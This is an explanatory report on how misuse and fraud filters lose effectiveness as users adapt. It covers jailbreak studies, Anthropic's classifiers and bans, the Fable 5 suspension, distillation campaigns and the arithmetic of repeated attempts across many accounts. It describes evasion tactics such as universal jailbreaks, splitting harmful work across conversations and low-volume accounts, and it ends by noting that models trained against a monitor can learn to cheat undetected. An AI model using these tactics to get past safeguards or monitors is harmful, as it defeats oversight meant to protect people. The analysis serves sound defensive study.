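| Month | Large frauds | Small frauds | Caught | Missed | True fraud rate in small payments | Recorded fraud rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 200 | 740 | 260 | 10% | 1% |
| 2 | 400 | 600 | 360 | 640 | 25% | 0% |
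| 3 | 200 | 800 | 180 | 820 | 31% | 0% |

The number of frauds caught falls by three-quarters, and a manager who sees only that number might think that fraud is disappearing. If the thieves hadn't switched, retraining would have meant only 20 fewer catches a month. Because they did switch, the bank misses more than 80% of the fraud by the third month.

Complaints eventually correct the records. Suppose that by the end of the third month, cardholders have reported half of the 180 small frauds that the filter missed in the first month. The bank now knows of 110 frauds among that month's 2,000 small payments, or 5.5%. If it retrains the filter on that month, the filter will start flagging small payments again, but thieves will have committed another 1,400 small frauds by then. The bank can train on recent labels, which leave out most of the frauds the filter missed, or wait months for better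 ones. It could avoid much of this problem by also investigating a random sample of unflagged payments. In the first month, 100 random checks of small payments would have found about ten frauds.

### The word "delve"

Readers of academic papers also had a filter of sorts, because words that chatbots overuse became much more common in papers after ChatGPT came out in late 2022. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) describes a study by Kobak and colleagues of more than 15 million biomedical abstracts, which found a sharp rise in hundreds of such words in 2023 and 2024. In the spring of 2024, researchers publicly named some of the words, including "delve" and "intricate", as signs of machine-written text.

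*Human-LLM Coevolution* (Geng and Trotta, 2025) tracked these words in the abstracts of papers posted on arXiv, a site for sharing research. "Delve" and "intricate" became less common after the warnings appeared in March and April 2024, while "significant" and "additionally" kept becoming more common.

This is better evidence of adaptation than the malware records, because the change came soon after the publicity and affected words that researchers had just named. If authors had stopped using chatbots, "significant" and "additionally" should have declined too. But word counts don't show whether authors deleted the words or AI companies released new models that used them less, perhaps for unrelated reasons.

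Someone who estimated chatbot use from the frequency of "delve" could have concluded that use was falling when it was rising. Suppose chatbots help to write 20% of abstracts and one in ten of those contains the word, so it appears in 2% of all abstracts. If chatbot use then rises to 30%, but half of the authors who find "delve" in their text remove it, the word appears in only 1.5% of abstracts.

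Combinations of words may remain a sign of chatbot use for longer than single words. *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?* (2025) found that words associated with chatbots increasingly appeared in the same papers, with the correlation between "delve" and "underscore" rising from 0.02 in 2022 to 0.31 in 2024. According to the study, this shows a change in language but doesn't prove how authors used chatbots. An author can also avoid these combinations by searching a draft for the words on published lists and replacing them.

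## How fast do misuse filters on AI systems lose their grip?

AI companies also use filters, and a user whose request is blocked can reword it and try again within seconds. A *jailbreak* is an input that gets an AI system to give help that its safeguards are meant to block. A *universal jailbreak* works for many different requests, so thousands of people can use one that a single person found. In tests, a filter that nobody updated slowly got worse over nine months, while people trying to break a new filter have sometimes succeeded within days.

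### How a misuse filter works

AI companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and some add a filter as a second safeguard. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a filter to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the two-stage version for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The first stage is a *probe*, a simple formula that takes numbers Claude computes anyway while writing a reply and turns them into a score for how harmful the exchange looks. The score is a running average over recent words, so a single odd word is unlikely to set it off. If it passes a threshold, the exchange goes to the second stage, a separate language model that reads the request and the reply together. The system then combines the two results:

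final score = 0.55 × probe's score + 0.45 × second model's score

The system refuses if the final score is too high. In a month of live traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage, and the full system flagged 0.05%.

Engineers use two stages to save money:

average cost = cost of first stage + share escalated × cost of second stage

In an earlier version, the first stage was a small language model that used a third as much compute as the second and escalated about 10% of traffic. If the first stage uses 1 unit and the second 3, the average is 1 + 0.1 × 3, or 1.3 units. The probe uses almost no compute and escalates about 5.5% of traffic, so the average drops to about 0.055 × 3, or 0.165 units. That is roughly an eighth of the earlier figure, which matches the saving Cunningham and colleagues report.

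The drawback is that harmful exchanges that the probe fails to escalate never reach the second model. The system's detection probability is therefore the share of harmful exchanges that the probe escalates, multiplied by the share of those that the second model catches.

Two stages also make dilution possible again, because the second stage checks only some exchanges. Suppose 100 of a million exchanges are harmful, and the probe escalates 55,000 exchanges, including 90 of the harmful ones. If the second stage catches 80% of those 90, it makes 72 hits in 55,000 checks, a hit rate of 0.13%. If engineers then lower the probe's threshold so that it escalates 100,000 exchanges, including 95 harmful ones, the second stage catches more misuse, with 76 hits, but its hit rate falls by about two-fifths, to 0.08%.

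Companies can respond to a flagged request without refusing it. When the filter on Claude Fable 5, a later model, blocks a request, the user gets a notice and a weaker model answers instead, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Companies can also review conversations afterwards and close accounts. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 conversations for 30 days so it can investigate jailbreaks, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

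### A filter left alone for nine months

Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, measured how quickly a jailbreak filter goes out of date. They compiled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests from February to December 2023, trained a filter on the first month, and ran it unchanged on the other nine. They set its threshold so that it flagged one harmless request in a thousand. The filter missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% by the last month.

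A company that counted only what its filter blocked would hardly notice this decline. If users sent 1,000 jailbreaks a month, the number blocked would fall by about 5%, from 998 to 945, while the number getting through would rise from 2 to 55.

The researchers then retrained the filter every week. The table shows the share of jailbreaks each version missed over the whole nine months.

| Filter | Missed, at a 1% false positive rate | Missed, at a 0.1% false positive rate |
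|---|---|---|
| Fixed after the first month | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Retrained weekly on human labels | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Retrained weekly on its own labels | 0.2% | 0.3% |

The figures for the fixed filter have a margin of error of about two percentage points, but those for the retrained filters are much more precise.

In the last row, the current filter labels each week's new requests, and engineers train the next version as if those labels were correct. The bank in the fraud example did much the same and ended up missing most of its fraud. For the jailbreak filter, this method worked as well as having people label every request. Piet and colleagues think this is because jailbreaks changed slowly. The filter still recognised nearly all of them each week, so the next version was trained on few wrong labels.

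The method needs enough human-labeled data at the start. When the researchers began with one week of human labels instead of a month, they couldn't get the false positive rate down to 0.1%. At 0.3%, the filter missed 2.7% of jailbreaks with weekly retraining and 4.5% with retraining every two months, which was no better than not retraining at all. To save money, they also tried retraining only on the half of the data that the filter classified with the least confidence. At a 1% false positive rate, this filter missed 2.2% of jailbreaks, slightly more than the one they never retrained.

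A sudden change would be harder to handle. Piet and colleagues tested the retrained filter on jailbreaks from two automated methods absent from its training data, and it caught 9% of one kind and 12% of the other. If such jailbreaks became common, a filter that learned from its own labels would label about nine in ten of them harmless. A slower monitor, which tests whether a suspicious message also makes a model answer other questions it should refuse, caught 40% and 59%, but it was worse at finding the ordinary jailbreaks in the main data.

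The gradual decline in the main test partly reflects how the researchers built the data. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks are simulated uses of 76 texts from a website where people shared jailbreaks and voted on them. For each day, they drew ten texts, favouring those with many or fast-rising votes, and combined each with a different harmful question. Most of the other jailbreaks came from online forums. The dates therefore show when a jailbreak was popular on a website, which may not be when people used it most. With so few texts, one newly popular text could also noticeably change the miss rate.

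The bigger limitation is that nobody was trying to beat this filter. Piet and colleagues built it after the jailbreaks had appeared, and they assume that attackers don't know about it. The rise to 5.5% is therefore ordinary drift and doesn't show how users would respond to the filter. Some of that drift may still be adaptation to the models' training, because AI companies were training their models to resist known jailbreaks in 2023 and users had to look for new ones. Malware writers may likewise have been responding to the antivirus products of their day.

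Users who could test their messages against the filter would probably have lowered its hit rate faster. The study also covers only jailbreaks that fit in a single message, and AI systems have changed a lot since 2023.

### Paying people to break the filter

Anthropic has tested its filters against people trying to beat them. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the first generation, named after a "constitution", a written list of what the filter should allow and block. Anthropic had its AI model generate thousands of example conversations from this list and trained the filter on them.

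In the first test, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours over two months looking for a single jailbreak that would get answers to ten forbidden questions. Nobody succeeded, despite a reward of up to $15,000. But the prototype filter refused too many harmless requests and was expensive to run, so Anthropic revised it. In an automated test with 10,000 computer-generated jailbreaks, 86% worked on the model alone and 4.4% worked with the revised filter, which added 23.7% to computing costs.

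Anthropic then put the revised version online for a week in February 2025 and invited the public to get past it on eight questions about chemical weapons. No one got answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, and Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks to be universal. The 339 people who got past at least one question together spent about 3,700 hours trying.

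The demo was easier to break than a real filter for two reasons. A grading program told participants at once whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the filter unchanged all week, although in normal use it could have patched the filter as soon as someone got through.

A universal jailbreak weakens a filter differently from drift. Let *s* be the share of attempts that use a jailbreak that always works, and *m* the miss rate for all other attempts. Then

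share missed = s + (1 − s) × m

If *m* is 0.2%, the share missed reaches 5.5% when *s* is 5.3%. So if one attempt in 19 used the jailbreak, that would weaken a filter as much as nine months of drift weakened Piet and colleagues' filter. Use could reach that level in a day if the finder posts the jailbreak online, or never reach it if he reports it to the company and tells no one else.

After the demo, further testing showed that the first generation was vulnerable because it judged requests and replies separately. Cunningham and colleagues replaced it with a filter that reads both together, then split that filter into two stages, and finally added the probe. They paid outsiders to attack all four systems. A *high-risk vulnerability* is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's. The last column shows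 the computation each system uses, with the first generation set at 100.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts | Live traffic refused | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Request and reply read together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Two stages with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

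The final system clearly saves computation. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that it adds about 1% to the computation needed to run the model.

The size of the drop in refusals depends on the baseline. Anthropic reports a drop of 87%, measured against the 2025 filter, which refused an extra 0.38% of harmless requests. But the first-generation system in the table refused only 0.073% of live traffic, and measured against that figure, the drop is about a third. The final system also refuses slightly more than the two systems before it.

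The evidence on vulnerabilities is weaker than it looks in the table. The final system had only one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts, so its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to 0.028 per thousand, and the top of that range is higher than the first generation's rate. Better evidence of progress is that the three newer systems together had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, less than half the first generation's rate. This comparison is still imperfect because the systems protected different Claude models, and the questions and rewards changed between tests.

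How long a filter holds also depends on who is attacking it. Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours of attempts. But nobody in the paid programme found one for the plain two-stage system either, and experts outside the programme did, with a lot of effort and automated tools. A filter that no one in a paid programme has broken may therefore still be broken by a few specialists.

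Cunningham and colleagues found that a successful jailbreak can make the model less useful. Claude Opus 4's score on a set of very hard science questions fell from 74% to 49% under one attack they studied and to 32% under another. It would be unwise to count on this, because a later paper by Zhu, Wang and colleagues reports that jailbroken models keep most of their abilities, according to PulseAugur's *Advanced jailbreaks show minimal capability loss in frontier AI models*.

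### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, a reported jailbreak led to the withdrawal of Claude Fable 5, a widely used model that Anthropic had released on 9 June. Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to a small group of trusted partners. Fable 5 had much stronger safeguards, including filters for dangerous cybersecurity requests, so that the public could use it.

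Within days, U.S. officials heard that researchers at Amazon had bypassed those safeguards. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from the two models, the first time the government had restricted an AI model this way. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality immediately, so it cut off access for everyone. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that the department acted after Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access to the model.

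The administration and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. The administration said a highly credible partner had reported it. Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and that the software flaws it revealed were minor and already known. After two weeks of review, Anthropic added that several weaker models could find the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code to exploit a flaw, but every other model Anthropic tested could do that too.

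Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but it says the Commerce Department's AI testing centre examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day, 19 days after the shutdown.

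The filter was only three days old when the order came, so it had not gone out of date. Amazon's researchers found a gap that had presumably been there from the start. Like an airport's score on last year's planted weapons, the 99% is weak evidence of how well the filter would stop the next method.

The filter also may not have failed at anything important. Anthropic sets its filters to block some requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin, and it made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. It believes the jailbreaks reported by the end of June got only requests in this margin past the filter. If so, counting successful jailbreaks would overstate the danger, and counting blocked requests would overstate misuse.

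The line between allowed and forbidden requests also moves. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four classes, from prohibited to benign, and tries to stop Fable 5 from finding software flaws that other widely available models can't find. As those models improve and can find more flaws, a request that counted as a violation one year may be acceptable the next. The number of violations would then fall even if users behaved the same way.

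### Does breaking a filter take more effort than it used to?

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has timed its own experts as they looked for jailbreaks in successive models. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, they found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested. But jailbreaks for biological misuse took 40 times as long to find in one model as in another released six months earlier. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes the time as rising from minutes to several hours.

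AISI found this improvement only in the models with the strongest safeguards and only for certain kinds of request. In a talk called *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of AISI says that his team still needs only about ten minutes to jailbreak models for some other kinds of harmful request, because companies have focused on a few dangerous subjects. The time also varies between companies, from about 30 minutes for some of the latest models to about five hours for others.

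Attackers have improved as well. In February 2026, AISI researchers reported that an automated attack had succeeded against leading filters but set off many flags in the process. CNAS thinks this began a period in which jailbreaks were easier to find. It reports that in April AISI needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. AISI found a jailbreak for single exchanges with Fable 5 within hours, and within days extended it to longer tasks that the model carries out by itself.

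This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement on 12 June that no tester had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. Both can be true if AISI's jailbreak worked on too few kinds of request to count as universal. CNAS doesn't call it universal. But the two accounts give very different impressions of how strong the filter was.

These times show which side was ahead when each model came out. They don't measure how fast a filter decays, because the models, the forbidden subjects and the attackers' tools all changed between tests. If experts needed seven hours to get past one model's filter in 2025 and six to get past a newer model's in 2026, the newer filter could still be much stronger, because the experts had better tools by then. To measure decay, testers would have to attack one unchanged filter every few months with the newest methods.

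A test by the research group FAR.AI avoids part of this problem by attacking several models under identical conditions. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026) estimates what it would cost an attacker to reliably jailbreak each of four leading models for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The estimates differed by more than a factor of a hundred. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro cost far less to break.

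The $14,000 is a lower limit, so the real cost could be much higher. The comparison covers a single moment, but repeating it could show whether the cost of breaking each company's newest model is rising. Attackers can also exploit the gap between companies by moving to a weaker model.

### What the refusal rate leaves out

All these tests measure how often a filter misses jailbreaks that researchers have collected, or how long invited attackers need to get past it. They don't measure how the hit rate changes on live traffic as users get to know the filter. Piet and colleagues say that testing on companies' own traffic would be most accurate, but that privacy concerns prevent them from doing so.

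The closest figure to an answer is the 0.05% of live traffic that Anthropic's newest weapons filter flagged between 1 December 2025 and 1 January 2026. It covers only one month. The filter was running in the background as a trial alongside the existing system, so users had little chance to learn what it would block and change their requests.

The refusal rate also isn't a hit rate, which is the share of flagged exchanges that are real attempts at misuse. Cunningham and colleagues define the refusal rate as the share of all queries that the system refused, whereas Anthropic describes the same figure as refusals of harmless queries. The two are almost the same if nearly everything the filter flags is harmless, which is plausible when very few users want help with a weapon. At a refusal rate of 0.05%, the filter would flag 500 of a million exchanges. Its hit rate would be 2% if 10 of those were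 real attempts at misuse, and 50% if 250 were.

Counting every flag also hides changes in misuse because most flags are false, as they were in the customs hall. If 10 of the 500 flags are real and half of the people behind those 10 give up or find a working jailbreak, the filter still flags 495 exchanges.

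## How far do the findings from policing and inspection carry over to AI?

AI companies ban accounts as well as refusing requests, and Anthropic publishes the number of accounts it bans in each half-year. That number rose from 1.1 million in the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025) to 11.4 million in the first half of 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). This could be because misuse grew tenfold, detection improved, or Anthropic started banning accounts for other reasons.

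### Millions of bans and no hit rate

| Half-year | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

The hit rate is the number of bans divided by the number of accounts screened, but these reports don't say how many accounts were screened. The hit rate would be 11.4% if Anthropic screened 100 million accounts in the first half of 2026, and 1.1% if it screened a billion. The share of accounts that break the rules is also unknown, so the figures don't show how many violators kept their accounts.

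The stated grounds for a ban have also widened. In August, Anthropic (2025) listed only violations of its usage policy. By January, Anthropic (2026) had added breaches of its consumer and commercial terms and use from unsupported regions, such as China. The total number of bans can therefore include someone in Shanghai who asked Claude to fix a spreadsheet as well as someone who asked it to write malware. The new wording appeared before the eightfold jump in 2026, so it can't explain the jump by itself, but Anthropic may have enforced the added grounds more strictly that year.

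One violator can also use many accounts, so the number of banned accounts can overstate the number of violators. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI labs of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for *distillation*, which means training one model on another's answers. Banning all of those accounts would add about 24,000 bans for three violators, and banning any replacement accounts would add more.

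Appeals give a rough idea of how many bans were mistakes. The 42,000 bans that Anthropic overturned in the first half of 2026 are about 0.4% of the total. If people who didn't appeal had been as likely to deserve a reversal as those who did, about 1.2 million bans would have been wrong. The true number is probably between these two, since people who did nothing wrong have more reason to appeal.

A company's count can also rise because it adds a new detector. Anthropic's reports of child sexual abuse material to the U.S. clearing house for such cases rose from 421 in the second half of 2024 to 15,079 in the first half of 2026. At first, Anthropic only compared uploads with known images. It later added a model that recognises new ones, which produced 2,018 of the latest reports. The model explains only a small part of the rise, because most reports still came from matches with known images.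 Anthropic also changed what it counted, from pieces of content to reports.

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) examined 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They scored each account's risk from 0 to 100, based on the attacker, how much the model could help, and the actual or potential harm. The share of accounts scoring medium or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. They conclude that attackers are becoming more numerous and more dangerous.

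The study can't show that there are more attackers, because Guru and colleagues picked accounts for which they had enough detail. They accept that better detection may have contributed to the rise in risk scores. Scores would also rise if minor offenders left. If a group has 67 low-risk accounts and 33 riskier ones, and 41 of the low-risk accounts disappear, the riskier share rises from 33% to 56% with no new attackers. The study also found "defense evasion" in 84% of accounts, but this refers to getting past victims' security software, not Claude's filters.

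OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, counts the networks it disrupts. Its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) says the company had disrupted and reported more than 40 since February 2024. Google published a tracker of distillation attacks in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). These are different measures, so adding bans, networks and distillation attacks would not produce a meaningful total.

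### Dilution when the filter reads everything

An AI company can't reduce its hit rate by adding checks if its filters already check every request. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes models that look for specific kinds of violation across user interactions in real time. But a company can lower the score at which a filter flags a request, which has much the same effect as adding checks.

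Suppose a filter screens a million requests and flags 500, of which 250 are real misuse. Engineers then lower the threshold, and it flags 2,000, of which 300 are real misuse. The share of flags that are real drops from 50% to 15%, and only 3.3% of the added flags are real. But the filter now finds 300 cases of misuse per million requests instead of 250. So the hit rate falls if a "check" means a flag that somebody follows up, but rises if it means a request that the filter screens.

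Anthropic's bans may show this kind of dilution. Between the last two half-years, appeals rose by 346,000 and successful appeals by 40,300, so about 11.6% of the added appeals succeeded, compared with 3.3% of earlier appeals. We would expect this if Anthropic had begun banning people on weaker evidence, but more lenient reviewers or one bad batch of automated bans could have produced the same numbers.

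Investigators who examine accounts by hand can check only some of them, so their hit rate could fall for the ordinary reason if they can tell which accounts are most suspicious, which may be difficult. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that, among 832 attackers, the least skilled used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. Whether an attacker used a chat window or a coding tool was not a useful sign of risk either. However, these findings compare attackers with each other, and telling attackers from innocent users may be easier.

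### What does a lost account deter?

A smuggler caught in the customs hall lost $4,900. Someone caught by a misuse filter usually loses an account, or nothing if the filter only refuses the request. Suppose a user could gain $100 and would lose an account worth $20 if caught. By the formula from the inspection game, he gives up only if the filter catches more than 83% of attempts, compared with 2% for the smuggler. If he could gain $10,000, the filter has to catch more than 99.8%. If he loses nothing when caught, only a filter that catches every attempt can deter him.

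The loss may also fall on somebody else. Anthropic describes criminals who stole a company's API key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. An API key is a code that lets software use Claude at the owner's expense, so when Anthropic cancels a stolen key, the thief loses only access he never paid for.

A ban should deter people more if they have one account in their own name and need it for work. But threat reports can't show how many people decide against misusing AI, because those people leave no record.

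Anthropic's results are hard to interpret. In its September 2026 report on misuse it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, Anthropic found no malicious use of its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, apart from one distillation case. Their stronger safeguards may have deterred misuse. But Fable was available for only about two of those nine months, and only a small group had access to Mythos 5. Some misuse may also have gone undetected.

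### Moving to another account or another model

In the distillation case, at least one group seems to have moved to other models. Anthropic says the Chinese company Zhipu tried to copy Fable's cybersecurity skills and gave up because the safeguards made its attacks less effective. Its employees then switched to an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, and to another American company's leading model, expressly because they thought their safeguards were weaker. If Anthropic had looked only at Fable's records, Zhipu would have appeared to stop.

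Changing accounts is even easier. Anthropic says the Chinese company Alibaba had two main pools of fraudulent accounts and quickly moved its traffic to the second when Anthropic banned the first, which had nearly 5,000 accounts. Commercial resellers run networks of such accounts and replace them as they lose them. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once.

At least two of the labs that Anthropic accused in February 2026 seem to have continued afterwards. In February, Anthropic attributed 3.4 million exchanges to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek, both Chinese companies. In September, it attributed 23 million to Moonshot over three months and 12.1 million to DeepSeek over 14 days. The counts cover different periods, and some of the increase may reflect better detection, since Anthropic can count only the exchanges it detects.

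All these accusations come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses. TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* reports that none of the three labs named in February had responded publicly by the time it was published. Alibaba did not immediately respond to the September report, according to CNA's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). China's foreign ministry has called similar accusations by U.S. agencies groundless, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic 揭 7 大 Claude 濫用類別 由網絡攻擊到導彈研發* (2026).

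There is some evidence that people move between providers in other kinds of misuse. OpenAI banned the people behind a covert influence operation in 2024, and Anthropic later exposed an operation that OpenAI linked to the same people. They may have moved because of the ban, or they may have used both companies' models all along.

People can also run a model on their own computers, where no company screens their requests. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user with links to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the user later asked it to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. According to the same reports, staff in the wider effort ran AI models locally. In Mali, a consultant used Claude to build a system for monitoring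 about 25 million SIM cards. Unwire.hk reports that the finished system ran on local models, so it kept working after Anthropic closed the consultant's account.

In company records, both cases could pass for successes, one as a refusal and the other as a ban.

But some people who could move to another model don't. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups, probably in China, that used ChatGPT to write posts and make cartoons about American technology policy. OpenAI blocks access from China, so they hid their location with virtual private networks (VPNs), although they could presumably have used Chinese models instead. OpenAI says it can't tell why they didn't.

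They may have thought ChatGPT was better. Quality matters to labs that want to copy a model. When Anthropic released a new model in the middle of one distillation campaign, the lab MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. A lab that has to use an older model is therefore worse off. A propagandist who needs short comments translated can probably use almost any model, so blocking him achieves little unless other providers block him too.

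### When an attacker can try again

A traveller with contraband gets one attempt per trip, but a user whose request is blocked can keep trying. If attempts are independent and the filter detects each with probability *d*, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

1 − dⁿ

With 99% detection, a single attempt has a 1% chance of success, but 100 attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success.

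Suppose the company bans an account after five flags. An attacker whose first five attempts all fail loses the account, so his chance of any success drops to 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5%. With ten accounts he can make 50 attempts, which raises his chance to about 39%. The table shows the chance of at least one success.

| Detection probability | 100 attempts, no ban | One account, ban after 5 flags | Ten accounts | A hundred accounts |
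|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 99% | 23% | 92% | Nearly 100% |
| 99% | 63% | 5% | 39% | 99% |
| 99.9% | 10% | 0.5% | 5% | 39% |

If the miss rate falls to a tenth of what it was, the attacker needs about ten times as many accounts for the same chance of success. At 99% detection, he needs 100 attempts on average to succeed once, which would use up about 20 accounts. At $20 each, those accounts would cost about $400. That may be too much for a curious teenager, but a company that can open accounts by the thousand could afford it.

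Real attempts are not independent. A filter that blocks a request will usually block an identical copy too. In the extreme case, it always misses the same 1% of possible requests and always catches the rest, so someone who repeats one request has a 1% chance of success however often he tries. An attacker who varies his requests does better, especially if he learns from refusals. If his chance of success rises steadily from 1% on the first attempt to 5% on the fifth, five attempts from one account give him a 14% chance of succeeding at least once, compared with 5% if his chance stayed at 1% on each attempt.

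The company also learns from failed attempts. If it notices that someone used the same card to pay for all ten accounts, and closes them all when it bans the first, the attacker again has about five attempts.

An attacker who finds a technique that works can also reuse it many times. Anthropic describes a lab that sent more than 12,000 test requests, each with a different technique for extracting Claude's reasoning. The vast majority failed, but the lab then used the successful techniques in a larger attack. Suppose, for example, that 1% of 12,000 tests succeeded and the lab sent a million more requests using those techniques before anyone updated the filter. The filter would have blocked 99% of the tests but only about 1% of all the requests. Attackers who copy a working technique from someone else don't need to run any tests.

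### Requests that look harmless

Some misuse gives a filter very little to detect. OpenAI says its models refused clearly malicious requests in the cyber operations it disrupted, so attackers mostly asked for innocuous pieces of work and probably put them to malicious use elsewhere. According to unwire.hk, weapons developers in Yemen split their work across separate Claude conversations so that no single request revealed the whole plan. Anthropic's safeguards blocked some but not all of the requests. A filter that checks each conversation separately can classify them all correctly and still miss the overall plan.

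Blocking everything that sounds suspicious would be a poor solution. OpenAI estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers use it to run them. If OpenAI flagged every conversation about a scam, up to three-quarters of the flags could be for people trying to protect themselves.

Attackers can also make an account look ordinary by using it less. Anthropic says Moonshot sent almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude through 5,380 fraudulent accounts in ten days, an average of fewer than six per account per day. Many honest users probably send more. Alibaba's traffic was much easier to notice because it reached roughly 800 exchanges per account on its busiest day.

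AI may help attackers find disguises faster. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking espionage group that used AI to check whether security products had detected its malware, and to keep changing the malware until they no longer did. Those products protected the group's victims, and the case doesn't show that anyone has automated attacks on Claude's filters in this way. But a similar loop could work against any filter whose verdicts attackers can see, and it could take much less time than the weeks Chilean fish vendors needed to learn how inspectors searched.

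### Can the screener get worse?

A filter can go out of date, as the jailbreak filter in Piet and colleagues' test did when nobody retrained it.

The people who check a misuse filter's work may have the same trouble as airport screeners, who tend to miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. In the first half of 2025, fewer than 3% of appeals to Anthropic against bans succeeded, so if people decide these appeals, they see dozens of justified bans for every mistake. They may also be under more pressure now, since appeals rose from fewer than 300 a day in the second half of 2025 to about 2,200 a day in the first half of 2026. A larger share succeeded than before, so there is no sign that reviewers responded by rejecting appeals automatically.

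### Advantages that customs officers don't have

A suitcase that airport inspectors don't open leaves with its owner, but an AI company can keep the requests its filters let through and look for patterns that no single request would show. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst, which looks harmless by itself but suspicious when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts. Anthropic also says it found accounts with shared payment methods and coordinated timing, and traced some of them to particular researchers at DeepSeek. It tries to link suspicious accounts to an organisation to act against all of them together.

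The company can also use stored traffic to test why flags have fallen. Suppose a filter flags 100 real attempts at misuse in January and 50 in June. Engineers then build a better filter and run it on the stored traffic from both months. If it finds 120 attempts in January and 60 in June, misuse on the platform has probably halved. If it finds 120 in both months, the old filter missed more of them in June. Neither result would show whether people who left the platform stopped misusing AI or moved to another provider. The company would also have to keep the January traffic until June, which a 30-day limit like the one Anthropic set for Fable 5 conversations would prevent.

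The company can also update a filter for all its users at once, whereas a customs service has to retrain its officers and buy new scanners for each airport. A method that gets past the filter can therefore stop working overnight, both for the attacker who found it and for everyone he shared it with. The company loses this advantage when people run a model on their own machines, because it can't change the filter or see the requests there.

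Even on its own system, the company can see from its logs which account sent a request but not always who wrote it. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude. One of these customers was analysing surveillance footage and believed he was using Moonshot's model. Anthropic thinks he was probably affiliated with the Chinese military. It could ban the accounts that relayed his requests but could not ban him, because he had no Claude account. Resellers also make distillation harder to detect by mixing its traffic with requests from unrelated customers.

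Companies can fill some of these gaps by sharing evidence. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) says its investigation of a Cambodian scam centre began with a lead from WhatsApp. Such leads can reveal misuse that a company's own filters missed, much as a second detector at customs can find what the sniffer dog missed. If outside leads keep revealing large operations while a company's own filters flag fewer cases, the company should suspect evasion.

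### When the filter watches the model

Developers also monitor AI models themselves, for instance to catch them cheating on tasks. If developers train a model to avoid the monitor's flags, the training can reward both honest work and cheating that the monitor misses, so the number of flags can fall even if the model cheats as often as before.

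## What slows the decay, and at what cost?

A developer can keep a monitor's flags out of training, so that training never rewards a model for getting past the monitor. A company can't hide its screening from users in this way, because they notice when it refuses a request or closes an account. It can only make their learning slower or more expensive, or find out sooner that they have learned to get past its filters.

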